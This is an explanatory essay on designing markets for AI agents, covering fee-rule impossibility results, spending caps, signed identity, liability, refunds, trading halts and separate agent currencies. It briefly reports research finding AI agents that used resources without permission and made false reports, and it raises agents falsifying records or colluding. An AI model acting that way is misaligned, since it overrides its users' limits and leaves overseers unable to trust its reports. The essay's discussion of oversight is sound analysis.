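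A second-price rule would not solve the problem. With the same three users and no base fee, both winners would pay 15. The producer could pay the third user 1 to bid 17.90 instead, and collect 35.80 instead of 30. Hao Chung and Elaine Shi proved that when space is limited, no useful rule can both be truthful for users and prevent the producer and a single user from gaining by such a deal. Even with unlimited space, a rule with both properties must pay the producer nothing. A user loses almost nothing by slightly changing an honest bid, so if the change raised the producer's income, the two could share the gain. The producer's income therefore can't depend on any bid, and it is zero when all bids are zero.

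Chung, Roughgarden and Shi later showed that even with a weaker condition on side deals, no useful rule with honest bidding can provide all three of EIP-1559's quiet-period guarantees when space is scarce. Real producers also profit from the order of trades, for instance by buying just before a large order. Maryam Bahrani, Pranav Garimidi and Roughgarden proved that with such producers, no rule with a meaningful welfare guarantee keeps both users and producers honest.

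A market for AI agents could borrow the idea of setting a price based on past demand and paying it to someone other than the operator. The operator would then need another source of income, such as a flat membership fee. It would also have to accept that agents will bid strategically when demand suddenly rises.

### Spending caps and verified identity

An honest operator and a truthful rule control only what happens inside the auction. *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum* (2026) cites research in which AI agents used resources without permission and made false reports. Spending caps limit what such an agent can cost its user. The software that checks messages between agents can enforce these caps, and larger bids can require the user's approval.

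A cap on each purchase does little harm to incentives. In a second-price auction, an agent with a value of 10 and a cap of 5 does best to bid 5. A total budget distorts incentives more. Suppose an agent has a total budget of 10 and enters two successive second-price auctions, each for an item worth 10 to it. The highest rival bids are 9 and 4. If the agent bids its true value in the first auction, it wins the item for a gain of 1 and cannot afford the second. If it skips the first auction, it can win the second for a gain of 6. The agent must therefore predict its rivals' bids, which truthful rules were supposed to make unnecessary. Caps on quantities are easier to handle. *Autonomic Federated-Market Orchestration for the Edge-Cloud Continuum* (2026) explains that an upper limit on each service preserves the structure that lets an operator allocate computing services quickly.

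Verified identity lets a market apply caps, fines and bans to the right party and prevents bidding under false names. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents carry signed digital certificates. A marketplace might certify that a seller has completed its past deals, and a buyer who trusts the marketplace can check the signature. If each person should receive only one share, the user would also have to prove that they are a unique human, for example through an iris scan or links to people already verified.

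These checks reduce privacy and exclude people who cannot or will not complete them. To protect privacy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget.

It is also unclear how long a bad record should last. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that records deter cheating, but permanent ones can steer all business to a few agents with long histories. If agents can erase or falsify their records, the deterrent may disappear.

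### Who pays for the damage

Hadfield and Koh compare two ways to hold someone accountable for an agent's actions. Under one, every agent that makes contracts is registered to a person or firm that answers for everything the agent does. But the law rarely holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and users may have little control over an agent told only to make a million dollars. Full liability could also make cautious users keep their agents out of the market.

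The alternative is to give agents legal personhood, as the law does for corporations. People could then sue an agent, and a court could seize its assets. But an agent with $1,000 has little to lose from a deal that might cost others $100,000, so the law would have to require larger reserves or insurance. This would make small agents expensive to run.

Tomašev and colleagues note that harm can arise from how several agents interact, even when no single agent is clearly at fault. They recommend treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity. Victims would then not have to work out which agent did what, but a court would still have to decide which agents belonged to the group. A seller whose agent merely matched public prices might have to pay for a scheme it did not know about.

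### Reversals and trading halts

Money for damages matters less if the operator can stop or undo a bad trade. Tomašev and colleagues propose three levels of oversight. AI monitors would flag suspicious trades, automated systems could then hold a payment or freeze an account, and people would review the hardest cases. This oversight requires records that nobody can alter.

Holding payments ties up money. An agent that spends and earns back the same $100 twenty times a day would need about $2,000 if every payment took a day to clear. Agents can also abuse reversals. A buyer can copy data and then ask for a refund, and a winning bidder can back out if the price falls elsewhere. Operators should therefore allow reversals only for specific reasons, such as fraud or failed delivery.

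The case for halting a whole market rests largely on the "flash crash" of May 2010, which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hadfield and Koh write that automated trading probably made the crash worse, and warn that copies of the same AI agent could make the same mistake at the same time. A halt gives people time to find the cause. But it also blocks honest trades, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts.

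False alarms can be a burden too. If a monitor checks a million trades a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it stops 1,000 honest trades. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of work a day.

### Separating agent markets from the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest keeping agent markets partly separate from the rest of the economy, so that a crash among agents does not spread. Agents could trade in their own currency, with limits and human oversight on exchanging it for ordinary money. A completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to buy things that people want, but the barrier protects less as the operator allows more exchange.

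A separate currency could also give every user the same budget for shared resources such as computing time. This follows the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction after which nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Even with equal budgets, however, more capable agents may still bid better. A truthful auction would not automatically fix this, because a currency that is useless outside the market has no fixed value to a bidder.

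No single company can create this separation, because it depends on what everyone else allows. Tomašev and colleagues expect that without deliberate coordination, agent markets will become closely connected to the human economy. They recommend starting with supervised trials on small problems, such as running a university's energy grid or sharing water among farms.

### Whether strict rules drive trade away

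One objection to all these limits is that agents can trade elsewhere. Most of the agent orders that Forter recorded in late November went through ordinary shop pages rather than the protocols built for agents. The reason may be convenience more than any wish to avoid rules, but it shows how easily agents can bypass a special channel.

Some rules attract trade, though. Firms register with the state partly because others would hesitate to sign contracts with a company they could not sue. Similarly, credible auctions, verified sellers and refunds for failed delivery protect the people who pay for them, so an operator can introduce them even if its competitors do not, and compete on trust.

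Trading halts, currency barriers and measures against collusion mostly protect outsiders. A seller who profits from high prices would rather use a platform that doesn't look for collusion, and each trader would like others to bear the cost of preventing a crash. Such rules therefore need to apply to all competing platforms. Hadfield and Koh suggest that governments might license agents for fields such as finance, or restrict them to approved platforms, and Tomašev and colleagues raise the possibility of banning trade with unregistered agents. But licences favour large firms that can afford the paperwork, and a national ban may move the trade abroad.
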